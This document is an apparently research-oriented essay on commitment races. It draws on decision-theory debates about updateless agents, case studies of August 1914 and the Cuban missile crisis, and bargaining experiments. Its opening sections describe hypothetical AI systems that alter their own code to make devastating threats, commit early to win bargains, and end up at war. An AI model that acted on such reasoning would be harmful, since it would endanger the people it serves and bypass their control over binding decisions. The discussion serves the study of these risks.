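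It also has a reason to wait, since it may make a better commitment once it knows more. Kokotajlo accepts this, but argues that the fear of being second will push agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. A small example shows how. Let winning be worth 6, giving way 0 and a crash −20. If Anna commits today, there is a 10% chance that she has overlooked something that will make her crash. Another day's thought would halve this. Committing today is worth 5.4 − 2 = 3.4, and committing tomorrow is worth 5.7 − 1 = 4.7, if she still can. But if she thinks there is more than a 28% chance that Ben will commit overnight, she does better to commit today and accept twice the risk of disaster. (This leaves out the chance that both commit today, which ought to make her more cautious.)

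When Anna commits, she knows less than she will when she has to live with the result. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The friend was lucky that she had no way to bind herself to the threat.

Agents may end up in conflict even if they commit only in self-defence. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they go to war.

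Suppose Anna's and Ben's systems have 100 units of water to share. Anna's can use all of it, but Ben's can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50 units, since that maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Anna's about 67 and Ben's about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If each system has committed to fighting for the rule that gives it more, their claims add up to about 117 units. Neither has tried to exploit the other, and they could probably have agreed on a rule if they had talked before committing.

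People seldom make such threats, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by altering its own code, and that other systems would find it easier to believe. He also doubts that reputation would restrain AI systems as much as it restrains people. Still, he is not certain the problem is a big one. A government with an AI advisor is only partly in the position he describes, because its rivals can't read its code and it can rarely bind itself overnight. But it could still rush to announce a position before the other side does, and it might then give its advisor less time to look for mistakes.

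### Deciding as if the evidence had not arrived

Throwing away the steering wheel is a crude way for Anna to stop later information from changing what she does. She might get the same result through her decision-making alone, by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before the evidence arrived, even when the evidence makes another action look better.

Suppose Ben can predict Anna perfectly, perhaps because both are AI systems and he can read her code. He chooses first whether to swerve or stay on the road, and she sees his choice before making hers. If she does whatever is best after seeing his move, she will swerve when he stays. He knows this, so he stays, and she gets −1. An updateless Anna compares whole policies in advance. If her policy is never to swerve, Ben will predict that and swerve, which gives her +1. She therefore adopts that policy, and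 she doesn't need to throw anything out of the window to commit to it. Under the policy she would crash if he stayed on the road, but she expects him to swerve.

In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed some of the decision theories in this family, says an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to any news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, and says such an agent has to decide whether to let a later action depend on a given piece of information. An updateless advisor could therefore read the whole message about the border, respond to the fog and not let the threat influence it.

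An agent that commits early has to choose its policy using its starting beliefs, which may leave out a great deal. If Anna chose "never swerve" without considering that a tree might block the road, she will not swerve to avoid one. Soto argues that no rule can determine when to let actions depend on information without relying on somebody's beliefs, and that agents with different starting beliefs may adopt policies that clash.

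The AI researcher Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that two updateless agents can end up back in an ordinary game of chicken. If each refuses to let its action depend on the other's demand, they are like two drivers who can't see each other. With a crash at −1000, keeping straight is the better bet for any driver who puts the chance of the other keeping straight below one in 1,000. If Anna and Ben both put that chance at one in 2,000, they will both keep straight and crash, even though each did what was best by their own starting beliefs.

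### Revising when a new possibility comes to mind

Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to deal with possibilities missing from an agent's starting beliefs. When the agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it asks what probability it should have given it at the start. It then follows the policy that would have been best given the corrected beliefs.

Suppose Anna has never imagined that the other driver's steering might be jammed, so that he would keep straight whatever her policy is. The idea occurs to her when the car ahead stays on the road. Let *j* be the probability that she should have given to a jammed driver at the start. The policy of never swerving is worth 1 − 1001*j*. If she is willing to swerve, Ben will predict that and stay on the road, so she gets −1 whether she meets him or a jammed driver. Never swerving is therefore the better policy only if *j* is below one in 500,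 the same limit as for the blindfold.

This is different from ordinary learning. If Anna never meant to swerve and the other car has stayed on the road, she can be sure that its steering is jammed, because Ben would have swerved. Reasoning in the ordinary way, she would then swerve. The open-minded Anna considers only how common jammed cars were to begin with. If they were one in 10,000, she keeps driving even though she knows they will crash.

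Fallen trees are an easier case. As long as Ben can't fell trees himself, a policy of swerving for fallen ones does not encourage him to stay on the road, so she would have wanted that policy no matter how rare fallen trees are.

| How Anna decides | A tree in the road | Ben, who can predict her | A driver with jammed steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what is best once she sees the situation | Swerves | Ben wins | Swerves |
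| Updateless, and never revises "never swerve" | Crashes | Anna wins | Crashes |
| Open-minded, and thinks jams more common than one in 500 | Swerves | Ben wins | Swerves |
| Open-minded, and thinks jams rarer than that | Swerves | Anna wins | Crashes |

Critics object that an agent with any power to revise its commitment loses leverage, and the third row shows how. Ben's steering works, but he stays on the road because he knows that if he does, Anna will start to consider that his steering may be jammed, and then swerve.

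Defenders reply that Anna has lost nothing she was entitled to expect. If she had known from the start that steering could jam, and had thought it more common than one in 500, she would have chosen to be willing to swerve, and Ben would still have beaten her. Refusing to revise would have done better against Ben, but it would have meant ignoring a danger she now thinks was worth guarding against.

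This reply seems right if the number of drivers with jammed steering doesn't depend on Anna. It is weaker if her rivals can jam their own steering. Once they know that she makes allowances for jammed steering, they may benefit from jamming theirs before they meet her. Her allowances then make jams more common, and the commitment race starts again.

She could instead revise her policy only when no rival could take advantage of the revision. She would swerve to avoid a tree but never to avoid another driver. Something like this would suit an advisor in a crisis, where many unforeseen developments are accidents. The advisor would still collide with a rival who really could not stop, however, and it would have to judge whether the rival had caused or faked an accident, which may be hard in the time available.

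DiGiovanni grants that open-minded updatelessness helps when a clash arises only because someone failed to think of another impartial way to divide things. If Anna's system had never considered the Nash solution, for example, it could reconsider its claim to 67 units of water. But he argues that open-minded updatelessness does not remove the incentive to make one's decisions independent of the other side's demands.

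### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Many people find it hard to believe that very intelligent agents would behave like this, because a war leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, and they should be able to see that. As Soto summarises Yudkowsky's view, superintelligent systems would surely be clever enough to coordinate on a deal that could not be improved for both sides. Kokotajlo considers a related argument, that a system which falls for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for so many other now-or-never arguments that it could never become dangerous. He hopes this is true but would not count on it.

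A common suggestion is that agents make fair demands and refuse unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide and Anna thinks 5 each is fair. If Ben demands 6, she accepts with a probability just below 5/6, so on average he gets slightly less than 5. If he demands 9, she accepts with a probability just below 5/9, and his average is again slightly less than 5. Ben therefore can't gain on average by demanding more than 5, and Anna doesn't have to threaten him with certain ruin.

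This works if Ben adjusts his demand to her policy. DiGiovanni asks why she should be confident that he will, when she is careful not to adjust her demand to his policy. Ben may have reasoned that most agents give in to unconditional demands, and committed to demanding 9 before he knew anything about her. In that case, they fight more than four times out of nine.

The scheme would also work if nearly all capable agents adopted it independently, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still model a dispute differently or notice different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on who an agent expects to face, so agents with different histories may learn to bargain differently.

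Yudkowsky has suggested another procedure for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each begins by offering the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. If the other side refuses, it offers 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. Since every later offer is worse for both sides, neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness, and they should end up with a somewhat wasteful deal instead of a war. DiGiovanni accepts that this works once both have agreed to it. But one agent may refuse to take part because it is confident that the other will back down anyway. It may also worry that its rival will demand more once the worst outcome is ruled out. The rival could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard to verify.

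Soto also questions whether greater intelligence makes coordination easier. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a system becomes more capable, but beating a copy of itself does not. Smarter agents will find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more for themselves, and it isn't obvious which will improve faster. One reader replied that agents should let their own reasoning change their policy, but should not let their observations change it. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto answered that some agents might see an advantage in exploiting others who follow this rule, and might commit early to do so. Proposals to delay commitments face a similar problem if one side can ignore the delay.

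These doubts don't show that capable agents are likely to fight. DiGiovanni expects such agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because fair demands are acceptable to a wider range of others, but he thinks the usual arguments overstate how certain this is. He also observes that an agent may bargain over something important before it is extremely capable. An AI advisor reaches that point when its principal first lets it make a binding commitment, which the principal might do mid-crisis because the other side seems about to commit.

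## Case reports: Germany in August 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis

On 1 August 1914 and 27 October 1962, unexpected news reached leaders who had already decided what to do. The German army paused for a few hours and then carried out its plan. President Kennedy put off an air strike that he and his advisers had prepared four days earlier. Participants left detailed records of both days, so historians can follow fairly closely what each leader knew and what he could still change.

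### What the German plan fixed in advance

By the end of July 1914, Austria-Hungary was at war with Serbia, and Russia was mobilising in support of the Serbs. Germany was allied to Austria-Hungary, and France to Russia. Britain had not decided whether to fight.

The German General Staff expected to fight France and Russia together. Russia was vast and its railways were sparse, so the planners thought it would need weeks to bring its full strength to the border. They meant to use those weeks to beat France, and assigned seven of Germany's eight field armies to the west. France had fortified the common border, so the strongest of these armies would go around it through neutral Belgium. To do this, they needed the railway junction at Liège within days and the railways of neutral Luxembourg even sooner. As Yellin describes, the Sixteenth Division was to seize Luxembourg's railways once Berlin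 declared mobilisation. The plan therefore required Germany to invade a neutral country almost as soon as it mobilised, while other countries' armies could assemble and wait.

German planners drew up the railway timetable in advance because thousands of trains had to share a limited number of lines and Rhine bridges. Until April 1913, they also kept an up-to-date timetable for sending the main force east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, then let it lapse because he expected France to join any war against Russia. He was probably right about France, but his decision left him with only one deployment plan.

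Germany warned Russia on 29 July that further Russian mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too, but it kept its planned attacks on Luxembourg and Liège secret because they depended on surprise. *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, a popular history from Mental Floss, reports that Russian decision-makers assumed Germany could mobilise without going to war, as Russia could. The secret attack plans therefore gave Germany no leverage over Russia, but the planners had given up flexibility to gain speed, not leverage.

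### Berlin, 1 August 1914

Germany had given Russia until noon on 1 August to stop mobilising, and noon passed without a reply. According to *On This Day*, which reprints a chronology from wartime London, German officials had drafted a declaration of war before the deadline. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, still waited until 4 p.m. in case Russia answered. He then gave in to the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, and arranged for the military chiefs to see the Kaiser. France had ordered mobilisation at 3.40 p.m. The Kaiser signed Germany's mobilisation order at about 5 p.m., and Moltke left the palace with it.

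Within minutes a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, who had sent it late that morning. He reported that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was about to offer to keep Britain neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser, who had dreaded a war on two fronts, now thought he could limit the war to Russia. An aide went after Moltke and brought him back.

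The Kaiser told Moltke to "march the whole of the army to the East". Historydraft's *Wrong Information* recounts that Moltke answered that redeploying a million men was unthinkable and that letting the French attack from behind would be disastrous. In his own account, Moltke wrote that he warned the result would be a disorderly crowd of armed men with no supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, who led the army to victory over France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

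They agreed on a compromise. The army would deploy as planned, mostly in the west, and could move troops east afterwards if France stayed out. But the Kaiser insisted that nobody enter Luxembourg until London had clarified the offer, and his staff sent word to the Sixteenth Division to stop. Moltke refused to sign the written order. Bethmann told London that German troops would not cross the French border before 7 p.m. on 3 August, which gave the British two days to reply. The Kaiser telegraphed his cousin, King George V, that for technical reasons mobilisation had to continue against both east and west.

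The halt came too late for one small party. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) describes how soldiers crossed into Luxembourg at about 7 p.m. and took a railway station, and how a second party arrived half an hour later to tell them it was a mistake. Meanwhile, nobody had stopped the diplomats in the east, and Germany declared war on Russia at 7.10 p.m.

Grey had spoken to Lichnowsky in a quite different tone that same day. In a telegram printed in The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*, he reported telling the ambassador that Germany's reply about Belgian neutrality was "a matter of very great regret". Historians still disagree about whether Grey briefly suggested British neutrality or Lichnowsky read too much into a looser remark. In an answer that arrived late that evening, George V said there had been a misunderstanding. The Kaiser sent for Moltke and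 told him, "Now you can do what you want." According to *On This Day*, German troops invaded Luxembourg very early on 2 August.

The Kaiser halted his army for about five hours over his chief of staff's objections, but he could not send it anywhere else because nobody had an alternative plan ready.

### Whether the trains could have gone east

After the war, some German officers said Moltke's answer had been wrong. In a 1925 book, Hermann von Staabs, a general who had once run the General Staff's railway section, calculated that the railways could have carried four of the seven western armies to the eastern front by 15 August, leaving three to hold off the French. He had a point about timing, because units first had to take in their reservists and horses, and most of the trains bound for the frontier would not leave until several days after 1 August.

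Staabs made his calculation at leisure, however, while Moltke had to answer on the spot, and the last eastern timetable was more than a year old. Staabs also had the railway staff's reputation to defend, and Moltke had his own to defend when he wrote his account of the meeting after losing his post. Nobody can now test the calculation, but it suggests that "impossible" meant something like "impossible without a plan", and that keeping the eastern timetable up to date, which would have taken some staff time each year, might have given the Kaiser a real choice.

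The telegram was wrong. If Moltke had agreed at 5.30 p.m. to turn the army round, his staff would have spent the evening rewriting orders for hundreds of thousands of men, and then had to restore the old ones at about 11 p.m. with France already mobilising. The halt at Luxembourg was a better response to unconfirmed news, because it delayed the army by a few hours and the Kaiser could undo it with one message. A party that can change course quickly also needs a way to check its information, or it will change course in response to rumours.

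The halt could not have lasted long. The plan required the army to capture Liège within days, and each day it waited at the border would have given the Belgians and French more time to prepare. If the British had taken until 3 August to answer, the Kaiser would have had to choose between breaking off talks and spoiling the only plan he had.

### Did the leaders lose control?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the outbreak of the First World War a "war by timetable". In his account, governments mobilised to frighten each other, and their military plans then led them into a war that few of them wanted. Van Evera (1984) traces much of the pressure to mobilise to Europeans' growing belief that attackers would win quickly, when in fact machine guns, barbed wire and railways increasingly favoured defenders. If both sides believe that attackers will win, each is afraid to let the other mobilise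 first.

In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (*International Security*, 1990–91), Marc Trachtenberg rejected the idea that the war was accidental. He argued that the political leaders fully understood what general mobilisation meant and knowingly took a risk. French and Russian officers had treated general mobilisation as equivalent to a declaration of war since they negotiated their alliance in the 1890s, and Germany had given its warning on 29 July. When the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, pressed the Tsar to order general mobilisation the next day, he had already concluded that war was coming and did not want Russia to enter it unprepared. Bethmann had resisted his generals' demands until the Russians moved.

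There is some evidence on the other side in a telegram summarised in *On This Day*, in which the Tsar told George V that he had promised the Kaiser not to move troops during negotiations, and that Germany had then suddenly declared war. This fits the view that the Tsar thought a mobilised army could stand and wait. But by then he was at war and wanted British help, so he had an obvious reason to present himself as surprised. Sazonov's advice is better evidence of what the Russians expected because it came before the outcome was known. The argument has continued into recent years, including in a 2017 forum edited by Jervis, Gavin and Labrosse, which contains Trachtenberg's article *New Light on 1914?*

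Trachtenberg seems to be right that the leaders did not blunder into war through ignorance of what mobilisation involved. But they might still have been unable to respond to news once they had given the order. On the evening of 1 August the Kaiser understood what he had ordered and wanted to change it, but could only delay it. He might not have stuck with the change for long, since he gave up as soon as the offer collapsed.

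### A plan to hit back over Cuba

In October 1962, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On 22 October, Kennedy publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. To keep watching the sites, he had to send U-2s within range of Soviet surface-to-air missiles (SAMs).

The next morning Kennedy and his advisers on the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm) discussed what to do if they lost a plane. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, they expected to recommend "immediate retaliation upon the most likely surface-to-air site". If attacks on the planes continued after that, they expected to have to deal with surface-to-air missiles across the island. Kennedy kept the decision to retaliate for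 himself. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, could make it only if the president was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear.

According to the tape transcript edited by Zelikow, May and colleagues, the plan was for Strategic Air Command, which flew the U-2s, to report a loss within about 15 minutes. Eight aircraft on alert could then destroy the site within two hours of the shootdown, so that Washington could announce the loss and the retaliation almost together. Somebody said they probably wouldn't identify which site had fired, and that this did not really matter. Kennedy foresaw that the Cubans might respond by strafing crowded airfields in Florida, and asked for photographs of the fields that afternoon.

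They also decided to announce that surveillance flights were continuing, but not to disclose how the United States would respond to an attack on one. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* likewise leaves the order for retaliation to the president. The ExComm had prepared a fast response without telling the Soviets about it or making it automatic.

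### Washington, 27 October 1962

Around midday on Saturday 27 October, a Soviet SA-2 missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had fired without approval from Moscow, but nobody in Washington knew that. Cuban gunners were also shooting at low-level reconnaissance planes (National Security Archive, 2022). Another U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigational error, and Soviet fighters had taken off to intercept it.

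The news arrived much more slowly than the plan assumed. When the ExComm met at 4 p.m., McNamara could report only that one plane was overdue and that several had apparently met ground fire, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee*. If events had gone as the advisers imagined on 23 October, the retaliation would have ended about two hours before that meeting.

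During the meeting General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, read a report that the wreckage was on the ground and the pilot was dead. He wanted to attack the site the next day. According to History News Network, which draws on the tapes, Taylor reminded Kennedy that the president had agreed to immediate retaliation. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, pointed out that the other side had fired the first shot. McNamara thought the time for a limited strike had passed. He said the United States had to be ready to fly 500 sorties on the first day, and that invasion was now almost inevitable.

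Kennedy wanted confirmation first, and asked whether Havana claimed to have shot the plane down. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had warned that nobody could infer anything from one reconnaissance plane coming under fire. Kennedy decided to send the next day's flights without fighter escort and choose a response afterwards. *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*, the official note by Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, records that Kennedy and his advisers were waiting to see whether those flights met opposition and how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, U Thant, replied to their messages.

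Kennedy was still considering retaliation. At 9 p.m., according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee*, he said that if American reconnaissance planes came under fire the next day, and the results of U Thant's talks were known, American aircraft should take out the SAM sites. He also called up 24 air reserve squadrons, which an invasion would need. He had replaced the original plan to hit one site within two hours with a possible attack on several sites a day later.

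### What made it possible to wait

Kennedy had kept the decision for himself and was present to make it. If he had been out of reach, the strike might well have gone ahead, because the delegation rule would have left the decision to McNamara. At the 4 p.m. meeting, McNamara was recommending that American forces attack anyone who fired on the next day's planes.

Waiting also did little military harm. The aircraft on alert could destroy a SAM site on Sunday as easily as on Saturday, whereas the German army in 1914 would have lost its head start. Delay did give the Soviets more time to work on the missile sites, and Kennedy worried aloud that a bad answer to Khrushchev would lose another 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs wanted to launch a major air strike on Monday and invade a week later, but Kennedy could wait a day without making any of these options useless.

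Because Kennedy had not announced the plan, he faced no audience costs for not using it, and the generals who knew of it could only complain. An undated planning paper in the CIA's *The NSC Executive Committee* proposed that the government tell the Soviets and the public where it stood after an attack on a plane, but even that paper left the specific action to depend on the circumstances.

Because the plan was secret, however, it deterred nobody. A Soviet air-defence officer deciding whether to fire on 27 October could not have known that eight aircraft were waiting to destroy his site. The secrecy also made the plan easy to suspend. Kennedy's restraint may have been wise, but it is not an example of a credible threat that allowed for backing out, because the threat had never been made.

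The two-hour schedule would also have sent the planes out on a mistaken view of what caused the shootdown. The advisers had pictured hostile Cuban action or a Soviet decision to escalate, but officers on the spot had acted without Khrushchev's authorisation. A shootdown was a clear and checkable trigger, but a poor guide to what Moscow intended.

### The missiles in Turkey

Kennedy was still publicly committed to getting the missiles out of Cuba, and he could not drop that commitment as easily. Khrushchev first offered to withdraw them if the United States pledged not to invade the island. Early on 27 October, he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, as History News Network recounts.

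The ExComm spent much of the 4 p.m. meeting on this demand. McGeorge Bundy warned of a serious reaction among the NATO allies if Washington seemed to trade away Turkey's missiles. Kennedy answered that refusing to discuss a trade and then attacking Cuba would also put them in a difficult position. After the meeting formally ended, Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why they would not make the trade if they were prepared to give up using the missiles in Turkey anyway. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought they could accept the trade and assign Polaris submarines to the area instead.

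That evening Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* reports Robert Kennedy as saying that the military was demanding that the president "respond to fire with fire", and that the government would have to do it. He also privately assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided that the Soviets never called this part of a bargain. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles, and the Americans removed the Jupiters by the following April.

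Only a few members of the ExComm knew about the assurance. At 9 p.m., after the brothers had made it, the rest of the committee was still discussing whether to put off a decision on the trade, and it told the ambassador to NATO not to bring up withdrawing the Jupiters.

History News Network, citing the tapes, disputes the long-popular account that Kennedy settled the crisis by cleverly answering Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring his second. The minutes also cast doubt on this account, since Kennedy predicted that if the American letter left out Turkey, Khrushchev would write back and ask for it.

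Secrecy helped Kennedy in both of that day's decisions. He could suspend the retaliation plan without publicly backing down, and the secret assurance let him make a concession without appearing to abandon a public position. Robert Kennedy presented his brother as being forced to act by his generals, some hours after the president had turned them down. The arrangement worked partly because Khrushchev was willing to keep quiet about it, even though he had nothing enforceable in return and had to let the world think he had given up more than he had.

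### The submarine B-59

On the same day, American warships were trying to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. They signalled by dropping practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal on 24 October, but the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the Soviet submarine commanders later said they never received it.

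The best-known account is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Orlov led the radio intelligence team on board. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45–50°C or more, and men were fainting from the bad air. After about four hours of pursuit, there was a blast stronger than the others. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff, and he ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that the war might already have started. He then calmed down, consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov describes a consultation and doesn't mention the vote found in the popular version, in which three officers vote on whether to fire and Arkhipov alone refuses.

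The National Security Archive (2022) places the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. American planes flew low over it, fired their guns and turned on searchlights. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Much of this account comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine.

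Arkhipov spoke about that night in public only once, at a conference in 1997. In the text of the talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he describes the planes, the gunfire and the searchlights. He says that a commander might instinctively have dived, after which nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or past it. He does not mention a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. But he was also angry at a newspaper article about the torpedo, which he saw as an attempt to defame Soviet commanders, so his silence proves little about whether there was such an order.

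Two other crew members, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, support the claim that Savitsky gave an order, though neither was on the tower. According to Peace News's description of the historian Serhii Plokhy's reading of their memories, Savitsky gave the order and changed his mind before the submarine surfaced, which agrees with Orlov's account. But *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders do not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov thought an accident was a bigger danger than a deliberate launch.

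The rules for using the nuclear torpedo are in dispute. The National Security Archive describes oral instructions to fire if an American attack holed the hull. This fits a 2002 press report, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, in which Arkhipov argues that the condition had not been met. But on another submarine, B-130, the officer guarding the torpedo told his captain, Nikolai Shumkov, that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov had ordered the torpedo prepared in order to impress the political officer, and said he did not intend to fire it because "we would go up with it if we did".

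The accounts agree that the crew heard explosions or gunfire they could take for an attack and could get no guidance from Moscow. Whether and when Savitsky gave the order is less certain. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that such conditions might more than once have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

If Ketov is right, a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov the time he needed. In Arkhipov's own version, the delay was also accidental. The searchlights came on a second or more before the guns fired and blinded the captain. He could not give orders until he could see again, and by then it was clear that the plane was firing past them. Soviet plans for automatic retaliation and the false missile alarm of 1983 raised the same problem of how much time a person would have to doubt apparent signs of an attack.

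### Comparing the commitments

| | German deployment, 1914 | Retaliation for a U-2, 1962 | B-59's torpedo, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could suspend it | The Kaiser, but only briefly | Kennedy, or McNamara in his absence | The officers on board |
| How fast news arrived | Hours, and the first report was wrong | Hours, instead of the planned 15 minutes | No usable word from Moscow |
| Whether the rival knew of it | Knew the threat to mobilise, but not the timetable for invasion | No | No |
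| Cost of a day's delay | A lost head start against France | Small, apart from work on the missile sites | Unclear, since the crew thought they might be under attack |

In both cases someone had the authority to stop, and the main difference was how useful stopping was. Kennedy had other options to try while the aircraft stayed on alert, and a message to Khrushchev was already on its way. The Kaiser could hold a division at the border, but his only plan lost value with each day of delay. An order to wait is much more useful when the committed action can be postponed without losing its value.

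Faster news would have helped some people more than others. The B-59 crew would have benefited greatly from one reliable message that there was no war. Kennedy may have benefited from slow news, because the 15-minute report would have reached him while the two-hour schedule was still feasible and before anyone had talked to Dobrynin. The Kaiser received an important but false message quickly enough to act on it.

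None of the three commitments was fully visible to the rival, which limits what we can learn from them about bargaining. The clearest example is the submarine's torpedo, which the Americans did not know about. It could not make them more careful, and they kept dropping charges around the submarine. Kennedy's approach to the U-2 resembles that of the leaders Reiter describes, who avoid tying their hands. He wanted a strong response available without being bound to use it. But the value of a way out of a commitment depends on how much it weakens the rival's belief in the threat, and a case in which the rival never heard the threat can't show that effect.

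### Limits of two famous cases

People remember these crises because one led to a catastrophe and the other came close. Choosing cases this way leaves out those in which a rival backed down early when faced with a rigid commitment and nothing went wrong. Two cases chosen this way can't support an estimate of *q*, the chance that a surprise makes a commitment ruinous, or of how often firmness works.

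One good result also does not show that waiting was safe. Kennedy could have avoided disaster even if waiting led to it nine times out of ten for presidents in his position. He was also lucky that Khrushchev wanted a way out as much as he did.

The cases differ in too many ways for anyone to say which difference mattered. Nuclear weapons made the leaders of 1962 much more afraid of war than those of 1914. Germany's leaders had to deal with several governments in a few days, while Kennedy dealt mainly with one. A flexible railway plan would probably not have kept the peace on 1 August, because the British offer came to nothing and Germany was already declaring war on Russia. Parts of both stories rest on recollections written down later, often by men with reputations to protect.

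The two crises are not independent. Kennedy had read *The Guns of August* earlier in 1962, and his brother later recalled him saying that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about October. He may have waited partly because he knew what had happened in Berlin in 1914.

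## Experiments with people on ignorance, reversal and automated threats

Small experiments can test the effects of a commitment by placing people in situations that differ in one feature, but nobody can rerun October 1962 to see whether Soviet officers would have held their fire if the United States had announced its plan to retaliate for a lost U-2. Researchers have run such experiments on ignorance, public threats and, more recently, nuclear weapons under a computer's control. Participants risk a few dollars or nothing, so the results are better evidence of how people think about commitments than of what a government would do in a war.

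### Choosing not to look

Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, tested whether people understand that not seeing the other player's move can be an advantage. In their game, two players, here called Anna and Ben, divide 100 points. Ben first chooses whether he will see Anna's demand before making his own, and Anna learns what he chose. Anna then demands some number of points, and Ben does the same. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

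If Ben looks, Anna can demand 99, which leaves him a choice between 1 point and nothing. If he cares only about points, he takes the 1. But if she knows that he won't look, she can't use a demand of 99 to make him settle for 1. Each then has to guess what the other will ask for, and an equal split is the obvious guess. So Ben should turn down the information even though it is free.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), gives the detailed figures. Of the 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen, 72 played this version of the game, half of them in Ben's role. They kept the same role for 15 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner in each.

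At first, fewer than 40% of the people in Ben's role chose not to look. The share rose to more than 85% towards the end and averaged 70.7% over all rounds. When Ben did not look, each side demanded exactly 50, the equal split, about nine times out of ten.

Another 44 people played a version in which Anna never found out what Ben had chosen. Not looking could no longer influence her, and on average only 18% of the people in Ben's role chose not to look. When Ben chose after Anna had made her demand, 11% did. In a final version, Ben had no choice and always saw the demand. The table shows the average points per round in three of the versions.

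| Version | Ben's choice | Anna's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna knows what Ben chose | Not to look | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Anna knows what Ben chose | To look | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Anna does not know | Not to look | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Anna does not know | To look | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Ben always looks | None | 48.9 | 34.6 |

Players in Ben's role who did not look earned about 15 points more than those who looked if Anna knew they had not looked, and about 12 points less if she did not know. This fits Schelling's view that a commitment the other side cannot see is a needless sacrifice. Ben's hidden ignorance hurt Anna too. She still demanded about 60 on average while an uninformed Ben demanded about 49, so they often ended up with nothing.

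Comparing people who looked at the demand with people who didn't is a little misleading, because they chose for themselves whether to look and may have differed in other ways. Those who looked were also more often playing early rounds. Comparing whole groups is safer. When Anna could see whether Ben had chosen to look, people in Ben's role averaged about 42 points over all rounds, compared with 34.6 for those who always saw the demand. People in Anna's role averaged about 46 instead of 48.9. Ben gained more than Anna lost because fewer deals fell through.

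Many of the failed deals seem to have come from resentment. When Anna demanded 80 points and Ben always saw the demand, about 70% of people in Ben's role asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing. In theory, being unable to see the demand should be worth about 49 points to Ben, the difference between getting 50 and getting 1. It was worth much less because people who saw the demand gave in far less often than the theory assumes.

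People also needed practice. Those who had earned more in earlier rounds by not looking were more likely to do it again, so many probably learned the tactic from its results. A government in a crisis does not have 15 rounds in which to learn it. The tactic may also be harder to learn in more complicated settings. Poulsen and Roos contrast their results with a 2006 experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which pairs of players acted as firms and chose how much to produce. Many players waited to see what their rival did, although moving early was always the better choice.

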